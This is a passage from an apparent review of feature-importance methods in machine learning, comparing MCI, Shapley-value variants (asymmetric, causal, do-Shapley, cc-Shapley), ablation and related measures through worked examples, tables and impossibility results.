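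Catav and colleagues suggest several shortcuts. If interactions involve only a few features at a time, checking small subsets is enough. Janssen and colleagues handled 130 features in an hour by checking what each feature adds to sets of at most two others. An analyst can also stop early. Suppose a feature has already added 0.3 to some subset, and every subset of four features comes within 0.3 of the full value. Nothing can then add more than 0.3 to a set of four or more, so the analyst can skip the larger sets.

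For the gene experiments, Catav and colleagues sampled 32,768 random orders of the features and took the largest value that each gene added in any of them. This sample covers at most about 1.6 million subsets and can miss the one to which a gene adds the most, so they describe the result as a lower bound on MCI. The result is a lower bound only if the value of each subset is known exactly.

### Noise raises the maximum

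Analysts estimate these values from limited data, and MCI favours estimates that are too high because it takes the maximum. The Shapley value takes an average, which lets errors partly cancel. Suppose that a feature is useless, but each estimate of what it adds has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average of 1,000 estimates will be very close to zero, while the largest will typically be about 0.03. Real errors are not independent, because the estimates come from the same patients, so the bias may be smaller.

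Catav and colleagues prove that the error disappears as the sample grows. Their guarantee applies when the value function is based on the share of cases that a model misclassifies. With 50 features, it takes more than 44,000 cases to guarantee with 95 per cent probability that every score is within 0.05 of its true value, even before allowing for the complexity of the models. The breast cancer data had only 571 cases, but the guarantee is conservative, so the scores may be much more accurate than it implies.

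Janssen and colleagues found signs of the bias in the same gene data. They shuffled the values of the 40 randomly chosen genes among the patients, so that any remaining association with the disease was due to chance. They then computed MCI on 200 different samples of 500 patients. The ten known genes got substantial scores, but all 40 shuffled genes also had median scores above zero. The scores varied little from sample to sample, which shows that stable scores can still be inaccurate. An analyst could shuffle each feature this way to see how high a score chance alone produces.

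Some failures would remain even with unlimited data. Janssen and colleagues reject the marginal contribution axiom because it requires credit for features unrelated to the outcome, like X2 in Example B. They also show that MCI can overlook interactions between correlated features.

### What the scores cannot express

MCI does not divide a total among the features, so its scores cannot support a statement such as "education accounts for a fifth of the variation in pay". In the example where X1 determines the outcome and 99 other features have a correlation of 0.5 with it, X1 scores 1 and each of the others scores 0.25. The scores add to 25.75, although the variance to explain is only 1. Dividing each score by the sum would not help, because the resulting shares would again depend on how many correlated features were measured.

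The scores can also be hard to compare, because each may come from a different subset. A feature that scores 0.5 might explain half the variance alone, or it might explain nothing until another feature is known. A researcher who plans to follow up the highest scores should check which subsets produced them.

Elimination also means that adding a feature can never lower another feature's MCI score, which researchers may not want. Suppose that someone studies drownings using ice cream sales, which get a high score, and later adds temperature. If hot weather explains the whole association, the ablation score for ice cream sales will fall to zero, but the MCI score cannot fall. This is reasonable if the question is whether sales are associated with drownings, but unhelpful if the researcher added temperature to find out whether the association would disappear.

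*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that reducing the scores of redundant features may be better than maintaining them if the goal is to measure what each feature contributes uniquely. The biologist with the pathway might want MCI scores to decide whether the pathway deserves attention, and ablation scores to see whether any one substance provides information that the others lack.

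## Using causal order to divide the credit

Grömping's exercise example shows that the data can look the same whether or not exercise reduces heart disease, so any score computed from the data alone must give exercise the same credit in both cases. Several researchers conclude that anyone who divides credit between correlated features should also use knowledge of which features cause which.

### Adding causes before their effects

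Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal order to divide the credit by dropping the symmetry axiom. Under the conditional value function, this axiom usually requires equal scores for two features that determine each other, such as height in centimetres and in inches. Frye et al. argue that if one of the two features causes the other, the analyst may want to give the cause all the credit, but symmetry forces an equal split.

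Without symmetry, some orders can count more than others:

φ(i) = Σ w(order) × [v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it)]

The sum runs over all orders of the features, with nonnegative weights w that add up to 1. Equal weights give the Shapley value. With any other weights, the resulting credits still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom.

Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge by giving zero weight to every order in which an effect comes before its cause, and equal weight to the rest. The analyst does not need to know the whole causal structure, since a single known cause and effect rules out half of the orders.

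In Example A, only one order remains. If X1 causes X2, X1 comes first and the shares of explained variance are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. If X2 causes X1, X2 comes first and gets 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for X1. The Shapley values are 0.68 for X1 and 0.32 for X2 whichever feature is the cause. In Example B, the disturbance X2 is one of the causes of X1, so it comes first and adds nothing. The noise-cancelling feature X2 therefore gets 0, and X1 gets 1.

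Even when the causal order is known, the analyst still has to decide whether credit should go to root causes or immediate ones. Frye and colleagues also allow the reverse rule, which puts effects before causes and so favours the most immediate causes. If X1 causes X2 in Example A, this rule changes the scores for X1 and X2 from 1 and 0 to 0.36 and 0.64.

Frye and colleagues use a version of the reverse rule to test for discrimination. They simulated two sets of university admissions in which men got in more often, mainly because women tended to apply to the more competitive department. In one set, men also benefited from referrals that did not appear in the data. Admission rates were similar in the two sets, at 62 per cent for men and 38 per cent for women without the referrals, and 64 and 36 per cent with them. When department was credited before gender, gender scored about zero without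 the referrals and more than zero with them. The test assumes that choice of department is an acceptable reason for the gap, which an auditor could not assume if they suspected the university of steering women towards the competitive department.

### Tests on census and brain data

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict high incomes from US census records. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, marital status and occupation. The scores divided up the network's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric score, about 3 percentage points of accuracy, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

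The order is plausible, since a person's occupation doesn't change their age or native country. But moving these four features to the front could not have lowered their scores in this experiment, and it raised the score of any of them that predicted a later feature the network used. The result therefore shows how much of the network's accuracy sex can account for by itself, but not that the asymmetric score is the right one.

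In a time series, the order is known. Frye and colleagues trained another network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 readings. The Shapley values were spread across the whole second, while the asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 readings. The running total of the asymmetric scores closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained only on the readings up to each point.

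These scores are useful for deciding how long to record, but they don't explain what caused the seizure, because the seizure causes the readings. Each recording also starts at an arbitrary moment, and starting it half a second later would have given the credit to different readings.

### Intervening on the world rather than on the inputs

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep symmetry and change the value function instead:

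v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] − E[f(X)]

Janzing and colleagues also wrote their value function with "do", but they meant setting the numbers that go into the model. Heskes and colleagues mean changing the features themselves, so that anything those features affect changes too. If a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature, typing "winter" into it doesn't change the temperature input, but a real change to winter would also lower the temperature. To compute the causal value function, the analyst sets the features in S, lets the features they affect change in response, and leaves their causes unchanged.

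The table uses the model f = x1 from Example A and the row (1, 1). It gives the scores of X1 and X2, in that order, under four explanations of the same correlation. The asymmetric scores use the conditional value function.

| Source of the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| X2 causes X1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
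| A hidden common cause | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| Each affects the other | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

Only the causal scores give X2 credit exactly when changing X2 would change the prediction. The asymmetric method gives X2 credit even when a hidden common cause produces the correlation, because it changes only the order and still relies on what an observer could infer.

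Heskes and colleagues also separate direct from indirect effects. When a feature joins a subset, its direct effect is how much setting it changes the average prediction if the missing features keep their previous distribution. Its indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts as a result. If X2 causes X1, setting X2 first has no direct effect, because the model doesn't use it, but raises the expected value of X1 by 0.8. If X2 is set second, X1 is already fixed and nothing changes. X2's score of 0.4 is therefore entirely indirect, and X1's score of 0.6 is entirely direct. Interventional scores include only direct effects, so they miss a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that affects the prediction only through other features.

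Asymmetric scores also have a weakness that causal scores avoid. Suppose a model returns 1 when two independent coins land differently and 0 otherwise. When it returns 1, the coins split 0.5 of credit equally, getting 0.25 each. If the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from the first coin to the second, nothing about the coins has changed, but the asymmetric scores become 0 and 0.5, while the causal scores stay at 0.25 each.

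Heskes and colleagues tried their method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a model made of decision trees on the long-term trend, two measures of season and four of weather, and treated the trend and season as possible causes of the weather. They then compared a day in October 2012 with one in December 2012. Both were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional scores gave almost all the credit to temperature on both days. The asymmetric scores gave most of it to season, while the causal scores gave credit to both season and temperature.

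They prefer the causal explanation because people usually compare an event with what is normal, and 13°C is mild for December but cool for October. This is reasonable, but they did not ask any users which explanation was more helpful. They also estimated the scores by assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution. The two measures of season cannot do so, because they are the sine and cosine of the date.

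### Axioms for causes of the outcome

The causal scores so far explain a model's prediction. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, apply the same idea to the outcome itself. A video streaming company, for example, may want to know how much discounts, bug reports and sales calls each contribute to keeping customers. With the average outcome set to zero, their axioms are:

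- Perfect assignment: the scores add up to the expected outcome when someone sets every feature to its given value.
- Causal irrelevance: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever other features are also set.
- Causal symmetry: two features get equal scores if setting either one has the same effect on the outcome, whatever other features are also set.
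- Causal approximation: the scores of any group of features add up to roughly the effect of setting that group, where "roughly" means the best fit by weighted least squares.

Jung and colleagues prove that the only score satisfying all four axioms is the Shapley value with v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], which they call do-Shapley. The value function follows from the axioms rather than being assumed. However, every axiom refers to the effects of interventions, so someone who thinks credit should depend on information instead will not find the theorem persuasive.

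They tested estimates of do-Shapley scores on simulated data from three causal structures, with the outcome equal to 3V1 + 0.4V2 + V3 plus noise. Their estimates had rank correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true do-Shapley scores, while conditional Shapley values had correlations of −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. The test shows that causal scores can be estimated from observational data when the causal structure is known. It cannot show which score is better, because the do-Shapley scores were defined as the correct answer.

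Hidden common causes can make such estimates impossible, however much data there is. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) make it easier to check whether the estimates are possible. They prove that the data determine all the scores if and only if the data determine the effect of setting each feature by itself. With 20 features, an analyst has to check 20 effects instead of more than a million.

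### Features that are effects of the outcome

Doctors often predict a disease from its symptoms, so the outcome causes some of the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. Once the reading is known, a large breakfast is evidence against diabetes, because it could also explain high glucose. Conditional Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader might take to mean that eating one protects against diabetes.

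Martin and Haufe find that causal Shapley values have the same problem, while do-Shapley gives zero to both features because neither causes diabetes. Their method, cc-Shapley, measures what observing a feature reveals about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention. Setting the glucose level this way breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast scores zero.

Example B has the same structure, with the signal and the disturbance both causing X1. The table gives the scores of X1 and X2 for two rows in which the signal, and therefore the prediction, is 1.

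| Method | Row (2, 1) | Row (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Causal | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| do-Shapley | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

The causal score of −0.5 is correct as an effect on the prediction. It is the average of the effects in two cases. If X1 is free to change, raising the disturbance also raises X1, and the two changes cancel in the model, so the prediction doesn't change. Raising the disturbance with X1 held fixed lowers the prediction by 1.

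The asymmetric method does well here, but Martin and Haufe object that it treats similar chains differently. A feature gets credit if it affects the outcome through a second feature, but none if the outcome affects it through a second feature, because the second feature then comes first in the causal order and already carries all the information. Their own method avoids this but gives up symmetry and efficiency. In the row (0, −1), its scores add up to only 0.5.

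### When the causal graph is uncertain

All these methods need at least part of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *shapr* (2025) is a software package that offers both asymmetric and causal scores. The user must put the features in a partial causal order and, for causal scores, also state which groups of features have hidden common causes.

The causal order is often unknown. Cheng and colleagues point out that biologists know that gene activity causes protein production, but don't know the effects that many of the genes have on one another. Dividing credit among the genes requires knowing those effects.

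More data may not reveal the causal order, because several graphs can fit the same data equally well. In Example A, the features are jointly normal, so their distribution is the same whichever one causes the other. Yet the asymmetric score of X1 is 1 or 0.2 depending on the direction. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that wrong causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert check it.

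Algorithms can sometimes find the causal graph from the data alone. Martin and Haufe did this for 3,000 simulated linear systems with eight features each. The conditions were favourable, because the algorithm relies on linear relationships and non-normal noise. They looked at how one feature's coefficient changed when they took a second feature into account. Where the second feature was mainly a common effect, like the glucose reading, observing it changed the coefficient considerably, but setting it by intervention did not.

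Errors in a discovered graph can carry over to the scores. *Causal SHAP* (2025) multiplies each feature's Shapley weights by its share of the total causal effect in such a graph. A feature with no path to the outcome gets a score of zero, so a missed arrow could leave a real cause with no credit.

Some errors matter less than this. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests a related method after removing, adding or reversing 25 to 75 per cent of the arrows in a graph. Extra arrows, and errors confined to genes that were not causes, did little harm.

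*Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) argues against relying on a single assumed graph. In work on recourse (advising people how to change an unfavourable decision), *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) fits a causal model to every graph that the data cannot rule out. An analyst could similarly compute scores under each of these graphs and report the range. If either feature might cause the other in Example A, the causal score of X1 lies between 0.6 and 1, so X1 gets more credit than X2 in both cases. With asymmetric scores, which feature gets more credit depends on the graph.

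### Whether other methods assume a causal structure too

Supporters of causal scores reply that an analyst who leaves out the causal graph still makes implicit causal assumptions. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, by Heskes and colleagues, proves that interventional scores equal causal scores if hidden common causes produce all the correlations between features, and that conditional scores equal causal scores if the features all affect one another.

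These proofs show when the scores give the same numbers, but people can use the other scores without accepting the corresponding causal assumptions. An engineer can still set one input of a program by itself. A conditional score describes what an observer can infer, and in Example A it is correct for all four sources of the correlation. Ablation measures lost accuracy, which a clinic can check without a causal graph.

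The reply is much stronger against anyone who uses these scores to decide what to change in the world. Suppose a hospital's model predicts heart disease from weight and blood pressure and ignores exercise, so exercise gets an interventional score of zero. If the hospital cancelled its exercise programme because of that score, it would be assuming that exercise has no effect on weight or blood pressure.

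## Which features deserve zero, and whether credit must add up

The hospital could defend the zero for exercise by pointing out that its model does not use exercise. A doctor could object that exercise prevents heart disease. Both may be right, because a feature can contribute nothing in several senses, and the methods differ in which of these senses they require for a score of zero.

### Five ways to contribute nothing

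A feature may deserve zero credit because the model ignores it, it adds nothing to any subset of the other features (a null player), it adds nothing given all the others, it is independent of the outcome, or it has no causal effect on the outcome. The table applies these five tests to four features from earlier examples, using the best possible model and explained variance as the value function.

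| Feature | Model ignores it | Null player | Adds nothing given all others | Independent of outcome | No causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy X2 in Example A, if X1 causes it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noise-cancelling X2 in Example B | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One of two coins, where the outcome is 1 if they differ | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, on average |
| Exercise that works only through weight and blood pressure | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

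None of the four is a null player, because a null player must add nothing at every stage. Explained variance never falls when a feature joins a subset, so only null players have a Shapley value of zero. A feature that correlates only with another useless feature is a null player, so *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* overstates its objection that a feature gets zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other feature. Still, where most features correlate with one another, few will score exactly zero.

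Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these conditions coincide under two assumptions. A reasonably smooth formula must determine the outcome exactly, and each feature must still be able to vary when the others are fixed. The formula then ignores a feature if and only if the feature adds nothing given the others. Copies violate the second assumption. If X1 and X2 are identical and Y = ½X1 + ½X2, the formula uses both, yet neither adds anything to the other. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proves the same equivalence for outcomes with random noise, provided the noise is independent of the features.

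They also show that if a feature is independent of all the others and adds nothing given them, it must be independent of the outcome. A redundant feature that still predicts the outcome, like the proxy in Example A, can therefore exist only when features are correlated. But a feature that is independent of the outcome can still add information given the others, even when all the features are independent, as in the coin example.

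Raskutti and colleagues define a feature as having no causal effect when setting it leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. If an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random, this is equivalent to the feature being independent of the outcome. By their definition neither coin has an effect, because setting one to heads leaves the chance of a 1 at one half. Yet turning that coin over would reverse the outcome every time. In their simulations, Raskutti and colleagues class similar features as causally relevant, which fits ordinary usage better than their definition does. The causal irrelevance axiom behind do-Shapley avoids the problem because it also covers what happens when someone sets the other coin.

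The simulations show that a method's evaluation can depend heavily on how null features are defined. Raskutti and colleagues generated ten kinds of data, each with six designed features and twelve unrelated ones. They measured how much of each method's credit went to null features, applying different definitions to the same scores. In one kind of data, the features formed chains in which each was a noisy version of the one before, and only the last affected the outcome directly. SAGE gave the earlier features substantial credit, which is a mistake if a feature that adds nothing given the others should get zero, but correct if credit should go to features that are associated with the outcome or affect it indirectly.

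*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* adopts a "minimal axiom" that requires a feature to score zero exactly when it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. One practical argument for this axiom is that statisticians have tests of conditional independence that limit the rate of false discoveries, whereas keeping the ten highest-ranked features does not. Ablation meets the axiom under standard assumptions, while the Shapley value and one-feature association do not.

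Ordinary permutation importance, which shuffles a column without regard to the others, also meets the axiom for the best model if no feature is an exact function of the others. An example from Ewald and colleagues shows why this condition is needed. Two identical features are unrelated to the outcome, and the model predicts x1 − x2. On unshuffled data it always predicts 0, which is the best available prediction. Shuffling X1 raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so permutation importance gives credit to a useless feature.

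The axiom is "minimal" only for someone who wants to know which features are needed when all the others are available. Ewald and colleagues point out that no score can show both whether a feature is associated with the outcome and whether it adds anything given the others, since neither implies the other. A doctor looking for every biomarker associated with a disease would miss the redundant ones if they followed the axiom.

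### Earaches and cancer

Harel and colleagues describe a feature that gains importance when a researcher measures something else. In their example, smoking causes cancer and makes people chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches, which are unrelated to cancer. A researcher without data on smoking who predicts cancer from earaches alone will correctly give earaches a score of zero. Once the data include gum chewing, earaches become informative, because a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to smoke than one with an earache.

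Suppose, for example, that a quarter of people smoke and a fifth have earaches, independently. Everyone who smokes or has an earache chews gum, and nobody else does. The risk of cancer is 10 per cent for smokers and 2 per cent for everyone else, so it averages 4 per cent whether or not people have earaches. Among gum chewers, however, the risk is 4 per cent for those with an earache and 10 per cent for those without, because gum chewers without an earache all smoke.

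A careless researcher might conclude that earaches protect against cancer. Harel and colleagues add that chewing gum might look like a cure, but this doesn't follow from their story. In the numerical version, gum chewers have a risk of 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for other people.

Let the value of a subset be the share of the variance in risk between smokers and non-smokers that it explains. Gum alone has a value of 0.5, earaches alone 0, and the two together 0.8. The Shapley value of earaches is therefore 0.15, and their ablation and MCI scores are both 0.3.

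Now suppose the researcher obtains the smoking records, which explain all the variance. The ablation score of earaches falls to 0 and their Shapley value to 0.05. Their MCI score stays at 0.3, because they still add that much to gum alone. The best model no longer uses earaches. They add nothing given the other features, are independent of cancer and have no effect on it. They pass every test in the table except the one for a null player, and both the Shapley value and MCI still give them credit.

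Gum is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Taking a collider into account can create an association between its causes, or between one cause and something related to the other. Martin and Haufe regard noise cancelling as the same phenomenon, and show that it can also reverse the apparent effect of a feature associated with the outcome. In their simulated patients, a high body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, and both high body mass index and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. Because the blood sugar measures are also features, conditional Shapley values make a high body mass index look protective.

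### How the methods score Examples A and B

The table below compares the methods on the two small examples. It includes one new method, MinShap, which Raskutti and colleagues also tested. MinShap credits a feature with the smallest amount it adds to any subset, whereas MCI credits it with the largest.

Some methods score explained variance. Others explain a single prediction, and for these the table uses the row (1, 1) in Example A and the row (0, −1) in Example B, where the signal and the prediction are both 1. The last four methods also need a causal graph, and the one assumed for Example A has X1 causing X2.

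| Method | What it scores | A: X1 | A: X2 (proxy) | B: X1 | B: X2 (noise-cancelling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature association | Variance | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ablation | Variance | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | Variance | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Proportional division | Variance | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| MCI | Variance | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MinShap | Variance | 0.36 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
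| Interventional Shapley | Prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley | Prediction | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Density-weighted Shapley | Prediction × density | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.059 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | Prediction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley | Prediction | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| do-Shapley | Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | Outcome | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Example A shows which methods credit a proxy, and Example B shows which credit a noise-cancelling feature. The two groups of methods overlap only partly. Ablation, proportional division and interventional Shapley values credit the noise-cancelling feature but not the proxy, because the best model needs only the noise-cancelling feature. One-feature association and cc-Shapley credit only the proxy, because it is the only one of the two associated with the outcome. The Shapley value for variance, MCI, and the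 conditional and density-weighted methods credit both.

MinShap, asymmetric Shapley and do-Shapley credit neither, but the asymmetric and do-Shapley scores for the proxy depend on the assumed graph. If X2 causes X1 instead, all four causal methods credit X2. MinShap needs no graph, but it gives zero to any feature that is useless by itself. It would therefore give both coins zero, although together they determine the outcome. In the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, MinShap gave zero to every feature when the outcome depended only on interactions.

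### Should credit require an association with the outcome?

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors have used noise-cancelling features, or suppressors, to test explanation methods. Their requirement, which they call the statistical association property, is that a feature may have a non-zero score only if it is associated with the outcome. A method may therefore credit a proxy but does not have to.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version of Example B. X1 is the signal plus a disturbance, and X2 is a second disturbance whose correlation with the first is c. If the two disturbances have standard deviations s1 and s2, the best linear model gives X2 a weight of −c × s1/s2 for every unit of weight on X1. The suppressor can therefore have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. This partly reflects the units, because recording X2 in units ten times as large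 would multiply its weight by ten. If each weight is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, the suppressor's is always smaller.

Many popular methods fail the requirement in this example, including permutation importance, both interventional and conditional Shapley values, and partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value assigned to one input. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, also fails. So do counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse a decision.

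The methods that pass mostly relate the model's output to one feature at a time. Pattern, for example, uses the covariance between each feature and the output, which is zero for X2 because the best model removes the part of the disturbance that is correlated with X2. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends this remedy to local explanations of more complex models. Shapley values based on R² also pass if the analyst reuses the weights of the full model, but they fail if the analyst refits the model for each subset, as the original method requires.

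Simulations support the formulas. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on data where the features associated with the outcome were known, and many did poorly when suppressors were present. In images, a watermark that overlaps the object to be classified can act as a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) measured how much importance methods gave to a watermarked area. According to Haufe and colleagues' summary, the methods gave higher scores to visually prominent features, whether these were informative, were a nuisance or had been absent from the training data. A user therefore could not tell from a high score which of these was the case.

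The coins are a serious problem for the requirement because each is independent of the outcome, so a literal reading would give both zero. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time misses such interactions. Their method, cc-Shapley, is guaranteed to give a feature zero only when the causal graph contains no open path between it and the outcome. The coins cause the outcome, so they can still get credit, while the suppressor in Example B gets none. This version of the requirement is more convincing, but using it requires knowing the graph.

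Defenders of model explanations can reply that a suppressor affects the output and should appear in any account of how the model works. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, to remove the rest, and that no single explanation can serve every user. They also note that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse. Methods that credit suppressors will therefore do well when explanations are tested by removing their highest-scoring features, so such tests cannot settle the dispute.

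Suppose Example B describes hiring, where X1 is a test result that reflects an applicant's ability plus an advantage from family background, and X2 measures that advantage. The best model subtracts X2, so its predictions are independent of background. This meets a common fairness standard called demographic parity. An auditor who saw a large score for X2 might demand its removal, but the predictions of the best model without X2 would have a correlation of 0.71 with background. A score of zero would also mislead, by suggesting that the company could remove X2 without consequence. The auditor needs to know both that the model uses X2 and that it does so to cancel an unfair advantage, which a single number cannot convey.

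### A feature and its copy

Deciding which features get zero doesn't determine how much credit the others should get. No score can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and duplication invariance together unless the features are worthless, although all three seem reasonable.

To see why, suppose a single feature is worth 1. Efficiency gives it a score of 1. If we add an exact copy, the two features together are still worth 1, because the copy contains no new information. Duplication invariance keeps the original's score at 1, and symmetry gives the copy the same score. The scores add up to 2, but efficiency requires them to add up to 1.

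The same problem arises when the study includes other features. Before anyone adds the copy, the scores add up to the total. Adding the copy doesn't change the total or, by duplication invariance, the existing scores, so efficiency requires the copy to get zero. Symmetry then requires the original to get zero too. The same argument applies to every feature, so every score must be zero, and so must the total.

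The proof uses neither additivity nor any formula for averaging over orders, so changing the average cannot satisfy all three axioms. The Shapley value and proportional division violate duplication invariance, because adding a copy lowers the original's score. MCI and one-feature association violate efficiency, because both columns keep full credit. Ablation satisfies only symmetry, because it gives both copies zero.

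An analyst could also give up symmetry by always adding the copy last, so that the copy gets no credit and no other score changes. As with asymmetric Shapley values, this makes sense only if the analyst knows which column came first.

### When a fixed total is useful

If features neither overlap nor interact, each adds the same value to every subset. All six variance scores in the table are then equal for each feature, and their sum over the features is the total, even without an axiom requiring it. The efficiency axiom makes a difference only when there is an overlap or a surplus to divide, which is also when people disagree about how to divide it.

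A fixed total is most useful for explaining a single prediction. If a bank's model puts an applicant 40 points below the average, scores that add up to −40 account for the whole difference. The applicant can check that the bank has left nothing out, and can compare the effects of income and debt in the same units. Without a fixed total, the scores might add up to −70 or −15, and it would be unclear what they measured.

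Dividing up a variance can also be worthwhile. Iooss and Prieur value Shapley shares because they are never negative and add up to one, which makes them easy to interpret. For example, an engineer can report that one uncertain input accounts for a third of the uncertainty in a simulation. The proportional scores of Herin and colleagues are also never negative and add up to one, but they give an unused proxy nothing. Requiring a fixed total therefore doesn't settle whether a proxy deserves credit.

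But a share of the variance may not correspond to anything the engineer can achieve. In Example A, the proxy has a Shapley share of 0.32. Measuring it exactly would remove 64 per cent of the uncertainty if X1 is unknown, and none if X1 is known. No measurement in this example removes 32 per cent. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* reports a similar criticism from Verdinelli and Wasserman, that the size of a Shapley value is hard to connect with any concrete property. Ablation and one-feature association scores each correspond to a definite change in explained variance, but they need not add up.

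A fixed total is of little use for ranking candidates for further study, and it can do harm. A biologist deciding which of a thousand genes to investigate has no total to divide among them, and a cut-off based on Shapley values could exclude a whole pathway only because the study measured many of its genes, which then share the credit.

Without a fixed total, the ten genes with the highest MCI scores might all carry the same information, so a laboratory that investigated all ten could spend its budget on a single mechanism. The biologist can reduce this risk by grouping highly correlated genes and choosing one or two from each group.

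## Whether one score can explain both the model and the data

Researchers often fit an accurate model, score its features and then treat the scores as facts about the world. That would be safe if a model that predicted the outcome perfectly always had the same scores as the data. Harel and colleagues stated this condition as an axiom and proved that it contradicts other axioms researchers already use. They proved the same of a similar axiom that links the scores for single cases to the scores for a whole dataset.

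### Averaging local scores

Their link between local and global scores requires the global value of each subset of features to be the average of its local values, and each feature's global score to be the average of its local scores. Without such a link, an explanation might present age as crucial to a loan model overall but irrelevant for every borrower.

The Shapley value meets the requirement because it is a weighted sum of values, so averaging before or after taking the sum gives the same result. MCI, the most that a feature adds to any subset, does not meet it, as Harel and colleagues prove with two cases and two features.

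| Known features | Value in case 1 | Value in case 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The first feature adds most in case 1 when the second is already known, and in case 2 when it is added before the second. It adds 1 in each of these situations, so its local MCI scores average 1. In the last column, it adds 0.5 in either order, so its global score is only 0.5. The second feature's local scores average 1.5, and its global score is 1. The local scores average higher than the global scores because each case can use its own best subset, while the global score must use one subset for all cases.

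Choosing a different rule for the local scores does not help. In a longer version of the proof, Harel and colleagues assume that any local values that never fall as features are added could also be the global values of a dataset whose rows are all identical. The average local score in such a dataset equals the local score, so the local rule must also be MCI.

A supporter of MCI can reject the requirement that a global score be the average of the scores for individual cases. The average of several maxima is never lower than the maximum of the averages, so under MCI a feature that matters overall must matter in at least one case. The puzzling loan explanation therefore can't arise, and the two scores differ only in size. Someone who needs global scores to be averages would instead give up the elimination axiom, because that axiom leads to the maximum.

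### Two perfect models

If a model predicts the outcome perfectly, each feature must have the same score whether the aim is to explain the model or the data. This requirement does not apply to models that predict imperfectly.

Suppose the outcome depends only on height, which the data record in both centimetres and inches. One perfect model uses only the centimetres and another uses only the inches. Under the model dummy axiom, inches get a score of zero in the first model and centimetres get a score of zero in the second. Since both models are perfect, the scores for the data must match the scores for both models, so both columns get zero. Any other feature also gets zero, because neither model uses it.

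The proof also requires that if a subset of features has any value, at least one of its members gets a non-zero score. So if every score is zero, no subset can have any value, even though height determines the outcome.

Harel and colleagues present this as a conflict with the Shapley value, but it affects only the interventional version, which satisfies the model dummy axiom. All perfect models agree on every row that can occur, so they have the same conditional scores, which are also the scores of the data. A supporter of conditional scores can keep the link and reject the model dummy axiom, and a supporter of interventional scores would do the opposite. Ablation with refitting satisfies both the axiom and the link, but it gives zero to each copy of height, so it breaks the condition that some feature must get credit.

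The lasso and ridge models of height create the same problem in practice. If the outcome equals height, someone one unit taller than average gets interventional scores of 1 and 0 under lasso and 0.5 and 0.5 under ridge, and the data give no reason to prefer either pair. Harel and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability, meaning that the data lack the information needed to separate the effects of the two columns.

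The theorem depends on features being exact copies of each other. If every combination of feature values can occur, two perfect models must agree almost everywhere, so they can't rely on different features. But few real models are perfect, and a dataset with closely correlated features may allow many models that are almost equally good.

### Good models that rely on different features

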